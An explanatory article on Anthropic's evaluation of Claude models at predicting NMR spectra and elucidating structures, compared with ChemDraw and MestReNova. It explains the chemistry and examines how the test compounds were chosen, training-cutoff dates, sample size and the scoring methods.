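# Anthropic's "Making Claude a chemist": what was tested, what was found and how far it holds

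## The June 2026 publication and the chemistry behind it

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy is the method chemists use most often to identify a molecule they have made. The instrument holds a dissolved sample in a strong magnetic field, sends pulses of radio waves into it and records how the nuclei of its hydrogen or carbon atoms respond. The result is a spectrum, a row of peaks that a chemist must match to the molecule's atoms to confirm its structure.

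On 5 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a test of how well its language model, Claude, does this work. A post on the company's website, *Making Claude a chemist* (2026), summarises the test, and a white paper by the Anthropic chemist David Kamber, *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (2026), gives the full account. The paper compares three versions of Claude (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) with two commercial programs that most chemists already have, ChemDraw 25.0.2 and MestReNova 17.0.0. All five did forward prediction, which is predicting the spectrum from a known structure. Only Opus 4.7 also attempted structure elucidation, or inverse prediction, which is working out the structure from the spectrum.

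On 20 recently published compounds, Opus 4.7 predicted the positions of hydrogen peaks more accurately than either program and roughly tied with MestReNova on carbon peaks. When it worked from peaks back to structures, it found the right structure on every attempt for eight simpler molecules. For seven denser ones, it was also given the structure of the reaction's starting material, and it found the right structure on at least two of three attempts for each.

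"Making Claude a chemist" evaluates existing general-purpose models and reports no new training. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as having no chemistry-specific fine-tuning, meaning no extra round of training on chemistry. The "making" in the title refers to a longer effort with outside chemists, of which this was the first publication. Anthropic built the model and also designed and scored the test, so the details of the design matter more than they would in an outside evaluation.

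Anthropic describes its claim as modest. It says Claude is "starting to meaningfully assist chemists" with translation, recall, and pulling information together, three everyday tasks that go alongside a chemist's own judgment. Translation means converting between the forms in which chemists record the same molecule: a whiteboard sketch, an instrument readout, a database query, and the notation of a patent. To show how much material is involved, Anthropic notes that CAS, the largest registry of chemical substances, lists over 290 million of them and grows by roughly 15,000 a day. The white paper covers only a small part of this work, dealing with spectra and structures written as text. Anthropic lists reading drawn structures and planning reactions among the tasks still to come.

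### Why chemists need a spectrum

A chemical reaction rarely gives a pure product. Some starting material survives, side reactions make close relatives of the intended compound, and solvent stays in the sample. An ordinary microscope can't show which molecule is in the flask, so chemists infer it from how the sample absorbs or emits energy. According to Kamber, chemists spend most of their characterization time confirming that they made the intended product. The two routine measurements are NMR and LC-MS (liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry, which separates a sample's components and weighs them). Kamber's *Automated processing of raw NMR and LC-MS data with Claude Opus 5* (2026), a follow-up from August, describes these measurements as how chemists learn both what they made and how pure it is.

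For example, ethanol reacts with acetic acid to give water and ethyl acetate, a common solvent. Gottlieb, Kotlyar and Nudelman (1997), in *NMR Chemical Shifts of Common Laboratory Solvents as Trace Impurities*, measured where the three organic compounds appear in a spectrum, along with several dozen other common contaminants. With chloroform as the solvent, ethanol and ethyl acetate each have a CH₃ peak, at 1.25 and 1.26 on the scale of the spectrum, which are too close to tell apart. Their CH₂ peaks are farther apart, at 3.72 for ethanol and 4.12 for ethyl acetate. A chemist who sees the peak at 4.12 but not the one at 3.72 can conclude that little ethanol remains.

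### Reading the spectrum of ethyl acetate

Chemists often use SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text, to enter molecules into a computer program or language model. Ethyl acetate is `CCOC(C)=O`. Each letter is an atom, and adjacent atoms share a bond. Parentheses enclose a branch, and the equals sign marks a double bond. The notation leaves out most hydrogens because each carbon is assumed to have enough of them to make four bonds. The string therefore describes a CH₃ group, a CH₂ group, an oxygen, and a carbon bonded to both a second CH₃ group and a doubly bonded oxygen. A carbon with a doubly bonded oxygen is called a carbonyl group. The same molecule has other valid spellings, such as `CC(=O)OCC`, depending on where the writer starts.

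The molecule has eight hydrogens in three different surroundings, and its hydrogen spectrum (written ¹H) therefore has three signals. These are the values that Gottlieb and colleagues measured in three solvents:

| Hydrogens | How many | Splitting | In chloroform (ppm) | In DMSO (ppm) | In benzene (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH₃ of the ethyl group | 3 | triplet | 1.26 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| CH₃ next to the carbonyl | 3 | singlet | 2.05 | 1.99 | 1.65 |
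| CH₂ next to the oxygen | 2 | quartet | 4.12 | 4.03 | 3.89 |

The position of a signal is its chemical shift. Electrons around a nucleus shield it slightly from the magnet. A neighbouring atom that pulls electrons away, as oxygen does strongly, weakens the shield and moves the signal to a higher value. A worked exercise from St. Francis Xavier University applies this reasoning to two signals. The one at 4.1 lies in the region for hydrogens on a carbon next to an electron-attracting atom such as oxygen, and the one near 2 lies in the region for a CH₃ group beside a carbonyl.

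Chemists give shifts in parts per million (ppm) so that results from different magnets agree. The zero point is the signal of a reference compound, tetramethylsilane, which the chemist adds to the tube. The shift is the distance from that signal in hertz, divided by the instrument's operating frequency in megahertz. Gottlieb's instrument ran at 300 MHz for hydrogen, so one ppm was about 300 hertz, and the CH₂ signal at 4.12 ppm was about 1,236 hertz from the reference.

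The area under a signal, called its integral, is proportional to the number of hydrogens that produce it. For ethyl acetate, the areas are in the ratio 3:3:2. A molecule with six, six and four hydrogens would give the same ratio, so it helps to have the molecular formula as well.

The third piece of information is multiplicity, the pattern into which a signal splits. Hydrogen nuclei behave like tiny magnets that can point with or against the field, and those on a neighbouring carbon add to or subtract from the field at a given hydrogen. The CH₂ group of ethyl acetate has three such neighbours. All three can point with the field (one arrangement), two with it and one against (three arrangements), one with it and two against (three), or all three against (one). The CH₂ signal therefore splits into four lines with areas 1:3:3:1, a quartet. In the same way, the two hydrogens of the CH₂ group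 split the signal of the neighbouring CH₃ group into a 1:2:1 triplet. The other CH₃ group gives a single line because the adjacent carbon has no hydrogens. Chemistry students learn this as the rule that *n* equivalent neighbours give *n* + 1 lines, and King's *1H NMR Spectroscopy for CHM 222L* teaches it with ethyl acetate as the exercise.

The spacing between the lines of a split signal is the coupling constant, *J*, measured in hertz. In ethyl acetate it is about 7 hertz for both the triplet and the quartet. The two values must match because each group splits the other, so matching spacings are a clue to which groups are neighbours. Drug-like molecules are harder to read because one hydrogen may have several neighbours with different coupling constants, and the lines can overlap so much that the chemist can only write "m", for multiplet.

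This information is enough to distinguish ethyl acetate from methyl propanoate, `CCC(=O)OC`, which contains the same atoms but has the oxygen and the carbonyl swapped. Both molecules give a triplet, a quartet and a singlet with areas 3:2:3, but their shifts differ. In methyl propanoate the oxygen is attached to the CH₃ group that gives the singlet, so the singlet is higher, at about 3.7 ppm, and the quartet is lower, at about 2.3 ppm. Chemists often have to distinguish between molecules much more alike than these, and the useful difference in shift may then be a few tenths of a ppm.

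Chemical shifts depend on the solvent. Moving ethyl acetate from chloroform to benzene lowers its three shifts by between 0.23 and 0.40 ppm. Kamber's paper counts a predicted hydrogen shift as correct when it falls within 0.20 ppm of the measured one, so a perfect prediction for chloroform would miss all three signals measured in benzene. Moving from chloroform to DMSO, one of the solvents in Kamber's test, changes each shift by less than 0.1 ppm. Kamber told each tool to predict for the solvent that the original chemists had used. Coupling constants hardly depend on the solvent.

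Hydrogens attached to oxygen or nitrogen are especially difficult because their signals vary as they form hydrogen bonds with the solvent, and because they can swap places with hydrogens from other molecules. Gottlieb and colleagues found the signal of ethanol's OH hydrogen at 1.32 ppm in chloroform and 4.63 ppm in DMSO. One family of compounds in the white paper contains an NH hydrogen of this kind.

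### Carbon spectra, exact mass and 2D NMR

Carbon gives a second, independent spectrum, written ¹³C after the isotope that responds to the magnet. That isotope is rare, so the signal is weak. Chemists normally record it with the splitting by hydrogens switched off, which leaves one line for each distinct carbon. Ethyl acetate has four, at 171.36, 60.49, 21.04 and 14.19 ppm in chloroform. A teaching text from the University of São Paulo explains that, in a nearly identical set, the line above 170 is typical of a carbonyl, the one near 60 could be a carbon next to an electron-attracting atom, and the two low ones are probably CH₃ or CH₂ groups. The carbon scale runs to more than 200 ppm, compared with roughly 12 for most hydrogens, so Anthropic's test accepts a one-ppm error for carbon that would be large for hydrogen.

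Neither spectrum gives the molecular formula directly. Chemists get it from high-resolution mass spectrometry (HRMS), which measures a molecule's mass so precisely that few combinations of atoms fit. In an ordinary mass spectrum, ethyl acetate (C₄H₈O₂) and a compound with the formula C₅H₁₂O would both have a whole-molecule peak at 88. High resolution separates them because their masses are 88.052 and 88.089. The formula then limits the possible structures. Four carbons with only single bonds and no rings would carry ten hydrogens. Ethyl acetate has eight, so it must contain one double bond or one ring, and the carbon line at 171 ppm shows a double bond.

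The spectra so far are one-dimensional (1D). A two-dimensional (2D) experiment produces a map with two axes, where each spot links two signals. Saurí (2026), in *The Evolving Landscape of NMR Structural Elucidation*, describes the three 2D experiments that matter most for small molecules. COSY links hydrogens that split each other's signals, usually two or three bonds apart. HSQC links each hydrogen to the carbon that carries it. HMBC links hydrogens to carbons two or three bonds away, so it can bridge an atom such as oxygen that has no signal in the hydrogen or carbon spectrum. In ethyl acetate, COSY would link the signals at 4.12 and 1.26 ppm, which confirms the ethyl group. HSQC would place the hydrogens at 4.12 ppm on the carbon at 60.49 ppm, and HMBC would connect them, across the oxygen, to the carbonyl carbon at 171.36 ppm.

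A molecule this small can be worked out without the maps, but in a crowded spectrum they may be the only way to learn which piece connects to which. They also take extra instrument time. Kamber left 2D data out of the tests, which matches what a chemist has at hand for a routine check but means that the paper's results don't cover problems where 1D data are not enough.

### How ChemDraw and MestReNova predict a spectrum

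ChemDraw is mainly a program for drawing molecules. When a user selects a structure and chooses a menu command, the program shows an estimated shift beside each atom in the drawing and a simulated line spectrum. The classic method for such estimates uses a table of increments. According to *How ChemNMR Pro Works*, a 2004 help page from CambridgeSoft, ChemDraw's publisher at the time, the program takes the typical shift of a key substructure, such as a benzene ring, as the base value, then adds or subtracts a tabulated amount for each group attached to it. If the table has no entry for a group, the program uses a smaller fragment of that group. In 2004 the hydrogen tool had 700 base values and about 2,000 increments, and the carbon tool used 4,000 parameters.

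Cheeseman and Frisch reproduce one such calculation for a carbon atom in the cancer drug taxol. It starts with a base value of 123.3 ppm for a carbon in a carbon–carbon double bond, applies corrections including −8.9, −7.4 and +17.3, and gives a final estimate of 138.5 ppm. A chemist can follow every step and see where a doubtful number came from. But the corrections come from simpler molecules, and adding them assumes that each group acts independently of the others, which becomes less true as groups crowd together.

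For that edition, CambridgeSoft's *ChemNMR Limitations* puts the standard deviation of the errors at 0.2 to 0.3 ppm for hydrogen and 2.8 ppm for carbon, and warns that polar solvents may make the hydrogen estimates much worse. The program then gave no estimate for hydrogens on nitrogen or oxygen. These figures are old. Version 25 may differ a good deal, and Kamber found that its predictions covered a larger share of the measured atoms than those of any other tool.

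MestReNova, often shortened to Mnova, is mainly a program for processing and analysing measured spectra, but it can also predict shifts. Its maker, Mestrelab, combines several prediction methods. One looks up atoms by HOSE code, which describes an atom's surroundings shell by shell, starting with the atoms bonded to it, then the atoms bonded to those, and so on. Atoms with the same code should have similar shifts, according to documentation from Chemaxon, another maker of chemistry software, and the more shells that match, the closer the shifts should be. So the program searches a database of measured and assigned spectra for atoms whose surroundings match as far out as possible. Another method uses a machine-learning model, trained on the same kind of data, to estimate shifts for surroundings that have no exact match.

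Mestrelab's *Ensemble NMR Prediction* describes how the program merges the results. Each predictor returns a shift and an estimate of its own reliability. A Bayesian procedure then combines the shifts, taking into account the stated reliabilities and how much the predictions differ. On a trial set of 13 molecules, the best single predictor had a mean absolute error (the average gap between predicted and measured values) of 1.63 ppm for carbon, and the combination reduced this to 1.3 ppm. Mestrelab calls that exceptionally good but admits that the trial was favorable, since most of the carbon atoms in those molecules had matches in its database out to four or five shells.

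That admission matters for any comparison on new compounds, because increments, HOSE codes and machine learning all depend on spectra that somebody has already measured and assigned. Even a very large database covers a tiny part of chemistry. Mestrelab cites a count of over 166 billion possible organic molecules with up to 17 atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulfur and the halogens. Certara's *Why do we need NMR predictors?* (2025) lists weaker performance on novel or uncommon compounds as a main drawback of predictors trained on samples. Calculating shifts from quantum mechanics instead requires no database of spectra, but Certara notes that it takes a lot of computing power and can take a long time. A language model presumably also depends on its training data, although nobody can inspect that the way they can inspect a table of increments.

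Chemists seem to regard MestReNova as a stronger predictor than ChemDraw. Columbia University's NMR facility advises users in its *Introduction to NMR Operation* that MestReNova predicts shifts better than simple programs such as ChemDraw, especially for carbon. MestReNova is therefore the more demanding benchmark for Claude's carbon results.

Both programs leave much of the work to the chemist. ChemDraw users compare predicted and measured peaks largely by eye. MestReNova can stack the simulated spectrum above the measured one and, when the user points at an atom, highlight where its signal should appear. But Mestrelab presents the program's "Predict & Compare" function as an aid to assigning peaks, and the chemist still makes the assignment. Forward prediction also requires the chemist to supply the structure. If the reaction took an unexpected course, the program can show a poor match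 for the expected product, but somebody still has to think of the right one.

### Software that starts from the spectrum

Programs that propose structures are older than either ChemDraw or MestReNova. *Knowledge Engineering in Chemistry* traces them to Dendral, a project that Stanford University scientists began in 1965, in the context of NASA's exploration of Mars, to identify molecules automatically from their mass spectra. The field is now called computer-assisted structure elucidation, or CASE.

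A modern example is ACD/Structure Elucidator. The user enters the NMR spectra and the molecular formula, which usually comes from HRMS. The program turns the links in the 2D maps into constraints on which atoms lie near each other, then generates every structure that fits the formula and the constraints. It predicts a carbon spectrum for each candidate and ranks the candidates by how closely the predicted spectrum matches the measured one. Forward prediction is therefore part of structure elucidation, and more accurate predictions improve the ranking.

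Elyashberg and Williams (2021) recount the history of ACD/Structure Elucidator, a program they both helped develop. The method can produce many candidates. In one early case, a breakdown product of a plant alkaloid, the program generated 1,268 structures in ten minutes and kept 111 after removing duplicates. One further 2D experiment helped the chemists settle on the second-ranked structure. In a larger trial on 60 natural products, the final ranking put the correct structure first in all but two cases, where it came second.

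These programs usually need 2D data. ACD/Labs' *Structure Elucidator Suite Overview* recommends at least a 1D hydrogen spectrum with COSY, HSQC and HMBC. For a rival program from the instrument maker Bruker, UW-Milwaukee's *Structure Elucidation from 2D Spectra using Topspin CMCse module* lists a hydrogen spectrum, HSQC and HMBC as essential. Kamber's argument that Claude's results are novel depends on this need for 2D data. The paper describes structure elucidation from 1D spectra and HRMS alone as a problem that software has historically handled poorly and that has been left to expert reasoning.

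Kamber writes that MestReNova helps to assign peaks to a known structure and does not generate candidates from a peak list. That is a fair description of its prediction tools, but Mestrelab sells a separate elucidation module for the same program that does generate candidate structures. Mestrelab's *Mnova Structure Elucidation Starting Guide* dates the module to version 12 and shows how to get from a formula and a set of spectra to a ranked table of structures. The module uses both 1D and 2D data, so it would not have been directly comparable on Kamber's 15 problems.

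The other qualification is that the first version of ACD/Structure Elucidator worked without 2D data. It relied on 1D NMR, infrared and mass spectra, and on a library of molecular fragments with more than 400,000 associated carbon sub-spectra. Its developers tested it on a Windows 95-era computer with 220 problems from student textbooks and spectrum collections, and it found the correct solution in 90% of them. The molecules had up to 20 or 25 non-hydrogen atoms. The program failed when its library held nothing resembling a large part of the molecule. Because natural products often have between 25 and 100 non-hydrogen atoms, the developers turned to 2D spectra for the second version.

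## How the test compounds were chosen and whether the models had seen them

All the test compounds came from ChemRxiv, a website where chemists post papers before peer review. They normally attach a supporting information file that lists the measured peaks of each new compound. Kamber says a chemist selected the compounds by hand, reading each preprint, keeping compounds whose NMR and HRMS data were complete and self-consistent, and copying out the peak lists, the solvent and the structure. The rule was to take the first new compounds in each preprint that met this standard, which left little room to pick favourites within a paper.

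The chemist left out compounds that the original authors had reported as mixtures of rotamers, which are forms of one molecule that differ by rotation around a single bond. When the rotation is slow, as it often is around the bond between a nitrogen and a carbonyl group, each form gives its own set of peaks. A SMILES string doesn't distinguish the forms, so it would be unclear which set a tool should predict. Leaving these compounds out makes the scoring cleaner, but it also means the test omits a problem that chemists who work with amides meet regularly.

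Kamber fixed the compounds before running any tool on them, which rules out testing many compounds and reporting only the ones that went well. It doesn't rule out bias in the earlier choice of preprints. Anthropic selected each family of compounds because it poses a different kind of NMR problem, so whoever chose the families had a view of what is hard. Kamber doesn't say how many preprints the chemist read or rejected.

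The forward-prediction set has 20 compounds, five from each of four families. Kamber drew the 15 compounds in the structure-elucidation set separately, from the same pool of preprints and under the same rules. Many of these 15 belong to the same four families.

### What each family tests

The chloropyridazines contain a six-membered ring with two neighbouring nitrogen atoms and a chlorine attached. They are in the set because of an NH hydrogen. The original chemists measured it in DMSO, where it exchanges with other hydrogens slowly enough to give its own peak, but the position of that peak is still hard to predict.

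Another family contains both maleimides and ynamides. A maleimide is a five-membered ring with a nitrogen between two carbonyl groups and a carbon–carbon double bond opposite the nitrogen. An ynamide has a nitrogen attached directly to a carbon–carbon triple bond. Heymans, Durand-Baudet and colleagues (2026) found a way to turn ynamides into maleimides, so their paper supplied both. The test compounds also carry a Boc group, a bulky group that chemists use to protect nitrogen during a reaction. The maleimides test predictions for carbonyl carbons beside a double bond, and the ynamides test predictions for the two carbons of the triple bond. A triple bond attached to nitrogen is rare enough that any predictor will have few measured examples to draw on.

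In the spiroketones, two rings share a single carbon atom. One ring contains a ketone (a carbonyl between two carbons), and a side chain contains a second. These compounds are difficult because they have CH₂ groups whose two hydrogens are not equivalent, which chemists call diastereotopic. The CH₂ hydrogens of ethyl acetate share one shift, but in a rigid, lopsided molecule one hydrogen may sit near a carbonyl while the other points away. The two then have different shifts and split each other's signals.

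The last family, the α-silyl methanesulfonamides, has a silicon atom on the carbon next to a sulfonyl group, which is a sulfur with two doubly bonded oxygens. Silicon holds its electrons more loosely than carbon does, so it shields the carbon beside it and lowers that carbon's shift, while the sulfonyl group raises it.

### Checking the dates against the training cutoffs

A language model's training text could include a preprint's supporting information. The model might then recall the measured peaks instead of working them out, and a good score would be weak evidence of how well it handles unpublished compounds. The usual safeguard is to test on material that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

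Anthropic states that all the preprints appeared after the models' training cutoff, and says it chose them this way to avoid selection bias. Late publication dates protect against memorized answers, though. Selective reporting is a separate problem, which is addressed by fixing the set in advance.

The statement about dates is wrong for one of the four preprints, *Enantioselective Michael Spirocyclization of Palladium Enolates* (2025), the source of the spiroketones. Kamber's reference list and the footnote to the post both cite this preprint (chemrxiv-2025-59lfh), and the reference list gives its title. ChemRxiv dates the preprint to 7 March 2025, and Strong, Chen and colleagues (2025) published the paper under the same title in *ACS Catalysis* on 6 July 2025.

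Anthropic's *Models overview*, a page for software developers, gives two cutoff dates for each model. The training data cutoff is the date of the latest training data, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. The training data cutoff is the relevant one for leaked answers, because a single document could be enough to leak an answer. It is January 2026 for Opus 4.7 and August 2025 for Opus 4.6.

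Anthropic's pages give different training data cutoffs for Sonnet 4.6. The developer page lists January 2026, with a reliable knowledge cutoff of August 2025, whereas the help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the training data cutoff. The difference doesn't matter for the spiroketones, because their preprint predates the earliest reliable knowledge cutoff among the three models, which is May 2025 for Opus 4.6.

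| Family | Date of preprint | Opus 4.7 (cutoff January 2026) | Opus 4.6 (cutoff August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiroketones | 7 March 2025 | about 10 months before cutoff | about 5 months before cutoff |
| α-Silyl methanesulfonamides | 21 April 2026 | after cutoff | after cutoff |
| Chloropyridazines | 22 April 2026 | after cutoff | after cutoff |
| Maleimides and ynamides | 2026, probably late April or later | probably after cutoff | after cutoff |

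Kamber gives only the year for the maleimide preprint. Its ChemRxiv number is higher than those of the two April preprints, so if ChemRxiv numbers papers in order, it was posted no earlier than they were.

Five of the 20 forward-prediction compounds were therefore public before every model's cutoff. Opus 4.7 can't have trained on the two preprints with exact April dates, whatever its cutoff. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the company released the model on 16 April 2026, five days before the earlier preprint appeared.

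However, a compound can be public before its preprint appears. Kordubailo, Borysov and colleagues presented the chloropyridazine work in a poster, *The assembly of fused pyridazines via one-pot sequence*, which apparently dates from 2025 and is hosted by the chemical supplier Enamine. The poster gives the range of products and their yields but no NMR peak lists, so training on it would not have let a model recite the answers in the forward test. Kordubailo and colleagues also mention older routes in patents, so some close relatives of these compounds may have been public for longer.

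The ynamides are a similar case. Gerard, Landrain and colleagues (2025), from the same research group as the maleimide paper, reported a related set of new ynamides on 25 September 2025, after Opus 4.6's cutoff but before Opus 4.7's. Nothing indicates that any test compound was among them, and learning from related compounds is a legitimate way to predict a spectrum. But "new" in this test means only that the exact molecule is new, and Opus 4.7 may have had more related compounds to learn from than Opus 4.6.

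### Whether Claude could have remembered the spiroketones

The availability of the spectra is weak evidence that Claude memorized them. The main article by Strong and colleagues discusses yields, selectivity and mechanism but has no peak lists. ChemRxiv lists a separate supporting file of experimental procedures and spectra. For Claude to recite the answers, Anthropic's training data would have to include that file, and Claude would have to remember long strings of numbers that it may have seen only once or twice. It would also have to connect those numbers with a SMILES string, although supporting information usually identifies a compound by its systematic name and a drawing.

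The results don't look as if the models were reciting published peaks, either. Spiroketones were the family on which MestReNova did best against Claude, and the only family with at least one compound on which it had the lowest hydrogen error of any tool. A model repeating the published peaks would have been almost impossible to beat there. Partial recall is harder to rule out, since it might only turn a poor prediction into a mediocre one. Kamber reports no direct check, such as asking the model to produce the peak list from the paper's title and the compound's name.

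The dating error probably hasn't inflated Claude's lead over MestReNova, because dropping the five spiroketones would remove every compound on which MestReNova came first for hydrogen. Dropping them would also leave only 15 compounds in three families, which is a weaker basis for any ranking.

Prior exposure is a bigger concern for the elucidation test, because remembering the reaction could help a model even without the peaks. The harder problems include spirocyclic ketones, for which Kamber supplied the structure of the starting material. According to the main article, such a starting material loses carbon dioxide and a small hydrocarbon group, and the remaining chain closes into a second ring. A model that had learned this could work out the product from the starting material and use the spectrum only as a check. A good chemist might reach the same product by reasoning, so success on these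 problems doesn't show whether Claude remembered the reaction or reasoned it out.

Outsiders can't check the date for some of the 15 problems. Kamber doesn't say which preprint supplied which problem, and the anilino-chloropyrimidines among the easier problems match none of the four titles in the reference list.

### Whether the other programs could have held the answers

The same question applies to ChemDraw and MestReNova, and Kamber does not say what their databases contain. The risk is very small for the preprints from April 2026, because Anthropic published its results on 5 June. A software company would have had about six weeks to collect the new spectra, assign each peak to an atom and ship an update.

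The spiroketones had been public for well over a year by then, long enough to have been added to a prediction program's database. This matters mainly for MestReNova, whose database search would find a perfect match if the same molecule were there. One more molecule would hardly change ChemDraw's table of increments. MestReNova did well on this family, which could be because its database held these compounds or close relatives, or because the spiroketones are built largely from ordinary rings and ketones and so resemble much of what chemists have measured before. The second explanation seems more likely, since someone would have had to assign the peaks by hand before the program could use them, but only Mestrelab could confirm which is right.

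### How much 20 compounds can show

Kamber scores the tools on 401 hydrogen atoms and 225 carbon atoms, but these are not all independent tests, because atoms in one molecule share surroundings and molecules in one family share a skeleton. In the spiroketone paper, for example, the first product that Strong and colleagues describe has a phenyl group on its side-chain ketone, the next has a methyl group in its place, and the following four change the size of one ring. These compounds fit Kamber's description of the family. A tool that gets the shared skeleton wrong will tend to make the same mistake in all of them. Taking the first compounds from each paper makes such close resemblance more likely, because chemists usually begin with their model compound and small variations on it.

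Under the standard statistical formula for this kind of clustering, a test with *n* compounds in families of *m* carries about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) unrelated compounds, where ρ is the correlation between results within a family. The 20 compounds count as 20 independent cases if ρ is 0, but as only four if ρ is 1, which means every compound in a family gives the same result.

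Nobody has measured ρ here. When tools are compared, ρ applies to the gap between their errors, since a molecule that is equally hard for every tool doesn't affect the ranking. MestReNova's wins fall in just two families, which suggests that ρ is well above zero. At an illustrative value of 0.5, the 20 compounds give about as much information as seven unrelated ones. Running each Claude model three times per compound is useful for measuring how much its answers vary, but it doesn't raise that number because it adds no new compounds.

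Using only four papers also limits what can be concluded from the averages. Kamber acknowledges that each family contributes a single class of failures and calls the rankings indicative rather than precise. Replacing one family could change the order of two tools that scored as closely as Opus 4.7 and MestReNova did on carbon. Tools further apart are less likely to switch places, but their ranking still applies only to compounds like these.

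Anthropic says it would ideally use several hundred compounds from 20 to 30 families, with at least 15 in each, to separate variation within a family from differences between tools. It would also add other ring systems with NH hydrogens, the solvents methanol, benzene and acetone, and versions of both tasks with 2D data. With 15 compounds per family, the set would contain 300 to 450 compounds. If ρ stayed at 0.5, these would be equivalent to roughly 38 to 56 unrelated compounds, five to eight times the current equivalent. Most of the gain would come from the extra families, since 300 compounds from the present four would be equivalent to only about eight unrelated ones.

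Having someone outside Anthropic choose the compounds would deal with the doubt about how the company picked the families, but this isn't on Anthropic's wish list. A larger test would also need fresh compounds for each new model. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 5, the model in its August follow-up, so that model may have seen the two preprints from April 2026.

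## Predicting where the peaks fall

The first experiment tested forward prediction, which ChemDraw and MestReNova already do. Kamber gave each tool a compound's SMILES string and the name of the solvent, and asked for the shifts of the compound's hydrogen and carbon atoms. The tools also predicted how each hydrogen peak splits, and these predictions were scored separately.

ChemDraw and MestReNova give the same answer every time, so Anthropic ran each once per compound. Claude's answers vary, so Anthropic ran each Claude model three times per compound and reported the average error across the three runs. Averaging the predictions instead would have cancelled some of the random error and made Claude look more accurate than it is for a chemist who asks only once.

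### How the scoring works

The 20 compounds have measured shifts for 401 hydrogen atoms and 225 carbon atoms. Kamber summarises the gaps between predicted and measured shifts, in ppm, in several ways. Suppose a tool predicts ten carbon shifts, and eight are off by 0.5 ppm and two by 5 ppm.

- The mean absolute error (MAE), or average gap, is (8 × 0.5 + 2 × 5) / 10 = 1.4 ppm, whether the predictions were too high or too low.
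- The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap: √((8 × 0.5² + 2 × 5²) / 10), or about 2.3 ppm. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so an RMSE far above the MAE is a sign of a few very bad predictions.
- The median gap is 0.5 ppm.
- The share within tolerance is 80%, because the tolerance window is ±1.0 ppm for carbon. For hydrogen it is ±0.20 ppm.

In this example, most of the predictions are inside the window, but the average error is well outside it because two badly predicted carbons contribute 10 of the 14 ppm of total error.

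The remaining measure is the per-compound win rate, the number of compounds out of 20 on which a tool has the lowest MAE. Kamber calculated it separately for each run of the Claude models, so Claude didn't get credit for the best of three attempts. The win rate ignores margins, so beating the next tool by 0.001 ppm counts as much as beating it by 1 ppm.

The hydrogen scores appear to count atoms rather than peaks, since 401 hydrogens is about 20 per compound, more than the number of separate hydrogen signals such molecules usually give. If so, a peak from several equivalent hydrogens counts several times. The Boc group on the maleimides and ynamides, for example, has nine equivalent hydrogens that give one easily predicted peak near 1.5 ppm. With one Boc group in each of the five compounds, these peaks would account for 45 of the 401 hydrogens. This lowers every tool's average error, so it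 shouldn't change the ranking much.

### Results for hydrogen and carbon

On hydrogen, Opus 4.7 had an MAE of 0.079 ppm, the lowest of the five tools and about 40% of the tolerance window. It also had the largest share of hydrogens within the window. Among the Claude models, Opus 4.6 came second and Sonnet 4.6 last.

On carbon, Opus 4.7 had an MAE of 1.37 ppm and MestReNova 1.48 ppm, which Kamber treats as comparable. The difference is small. If both figures cover all 225 carbons, it amounts to about 25 ppm of error in total, so an extra 8 or 9 ppm of error on each of three carbons in Opus 4.7's predictions would erase it.

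Anthropic's post says that the gaps between predicted and measured peaks fell within the window a chemist would call correct. Opus 4.7's average gap on hydrogen did, but on carbon even the two best averages are outside the window, so the statement can hold for only some of the atoms.

Opus 4.7 won on most of the 20 compounds for both nuclei. MestReNova's wins were all among the chloropyridazines and the spiroketones. Opus 4.7's average error varied less between runs than it differed from the next tool's. But the winner on individual compounds changed so often that, according to Kamber, win rates from a single run would have been substantially wrong. A chemist is usually working with one compound, so this instability matters more in practice than the steady average suggests.

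### Errors by family

The three Claude models differed most on the NH hydrogen of the chloropyridazines, which the original chemists measured at 6.8 to 7.9 ppm. Opus 4.7 consistently placed it slightly too low. Opus 4.6's predictions were scattered across several ppm. Sonnet 4.6 put it between 10 and 13 ppm, a region more typical of carboxylic acids.

This one kind of hydrogen can account for much of the difference between the models' averages. If each of the five chloropyridazines has one, Sonnet 4.6's predictions for these five hydrogens were each off by 2.1 to 6.2 ppm. Averaged over 401 hydrogens, those errors would add 0.03 to 0.08 ppm to its MAE, and the upper figure is as large as Opus 4.7's average error.

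Kamber separates the bias of such errors, which is the average error with its sign kept, from their spread, which is the standard deviation around that average. A chemist who knows that a tool always places a certain hydrogen 0.3 ppm too low can correct for it, but scatter like Opus 4.6's has no consistent offset to correct.

Both Opus models also tended to predict peaks that were too low for the ring carbons of the chloropyridazines. Sonnet 4.6's errors on those carbons were large but went in both directions. Opus 4.7 did better on the maleimides, the spiroketones and the silicon compounds, where it had either the lowest average error or the smallest spread of any tool.

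Every tool predicted carbonyl carbons slightly too low. Kamber points out that a chemist who checked one tool against another wouldn't notice the error, because the tools would agree. Agreement between Claude and MestReNova on a carbonyl is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kamber doesn't say what causes the shared bias, but it may arise because the tools ultimately depend on similar published data.

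### Pairing predictions with atoms

To measure the gaps between predicted and measured peaks, the scorer first has to pair them. Published peak lists often omit which atom produced each peak, so Kamber used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total gap.

This pairing can hide mistakes. Suppose a molecule has two hydrogens measured at 7.20 and 7.60 ppm, and a tool gets them the wrong way round, predicting 7.58 for the first and 7.25 for the second. Compared atom by atom, the predictions are off by 0.38 and 0.35 ppm, a mean error of 0.365 ppm. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs 7.25 with 7.20 and 7.58 with 7.60, which reduces the errors to 0.05 and 0.02 ppm and the mean to 0.035 ppm.

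Best matching removes the error from swaps, where one prediction is too high and another too low by similar amounts, but it doesn't remove the error when predictions are too high or too low overall. The total gap after matching is always at least as large as the difference between the sum of the predictions and the sum of the measurements, so a tool that predicts every shift 0.3 ppm too low will still have an error of 0.3 ppm.

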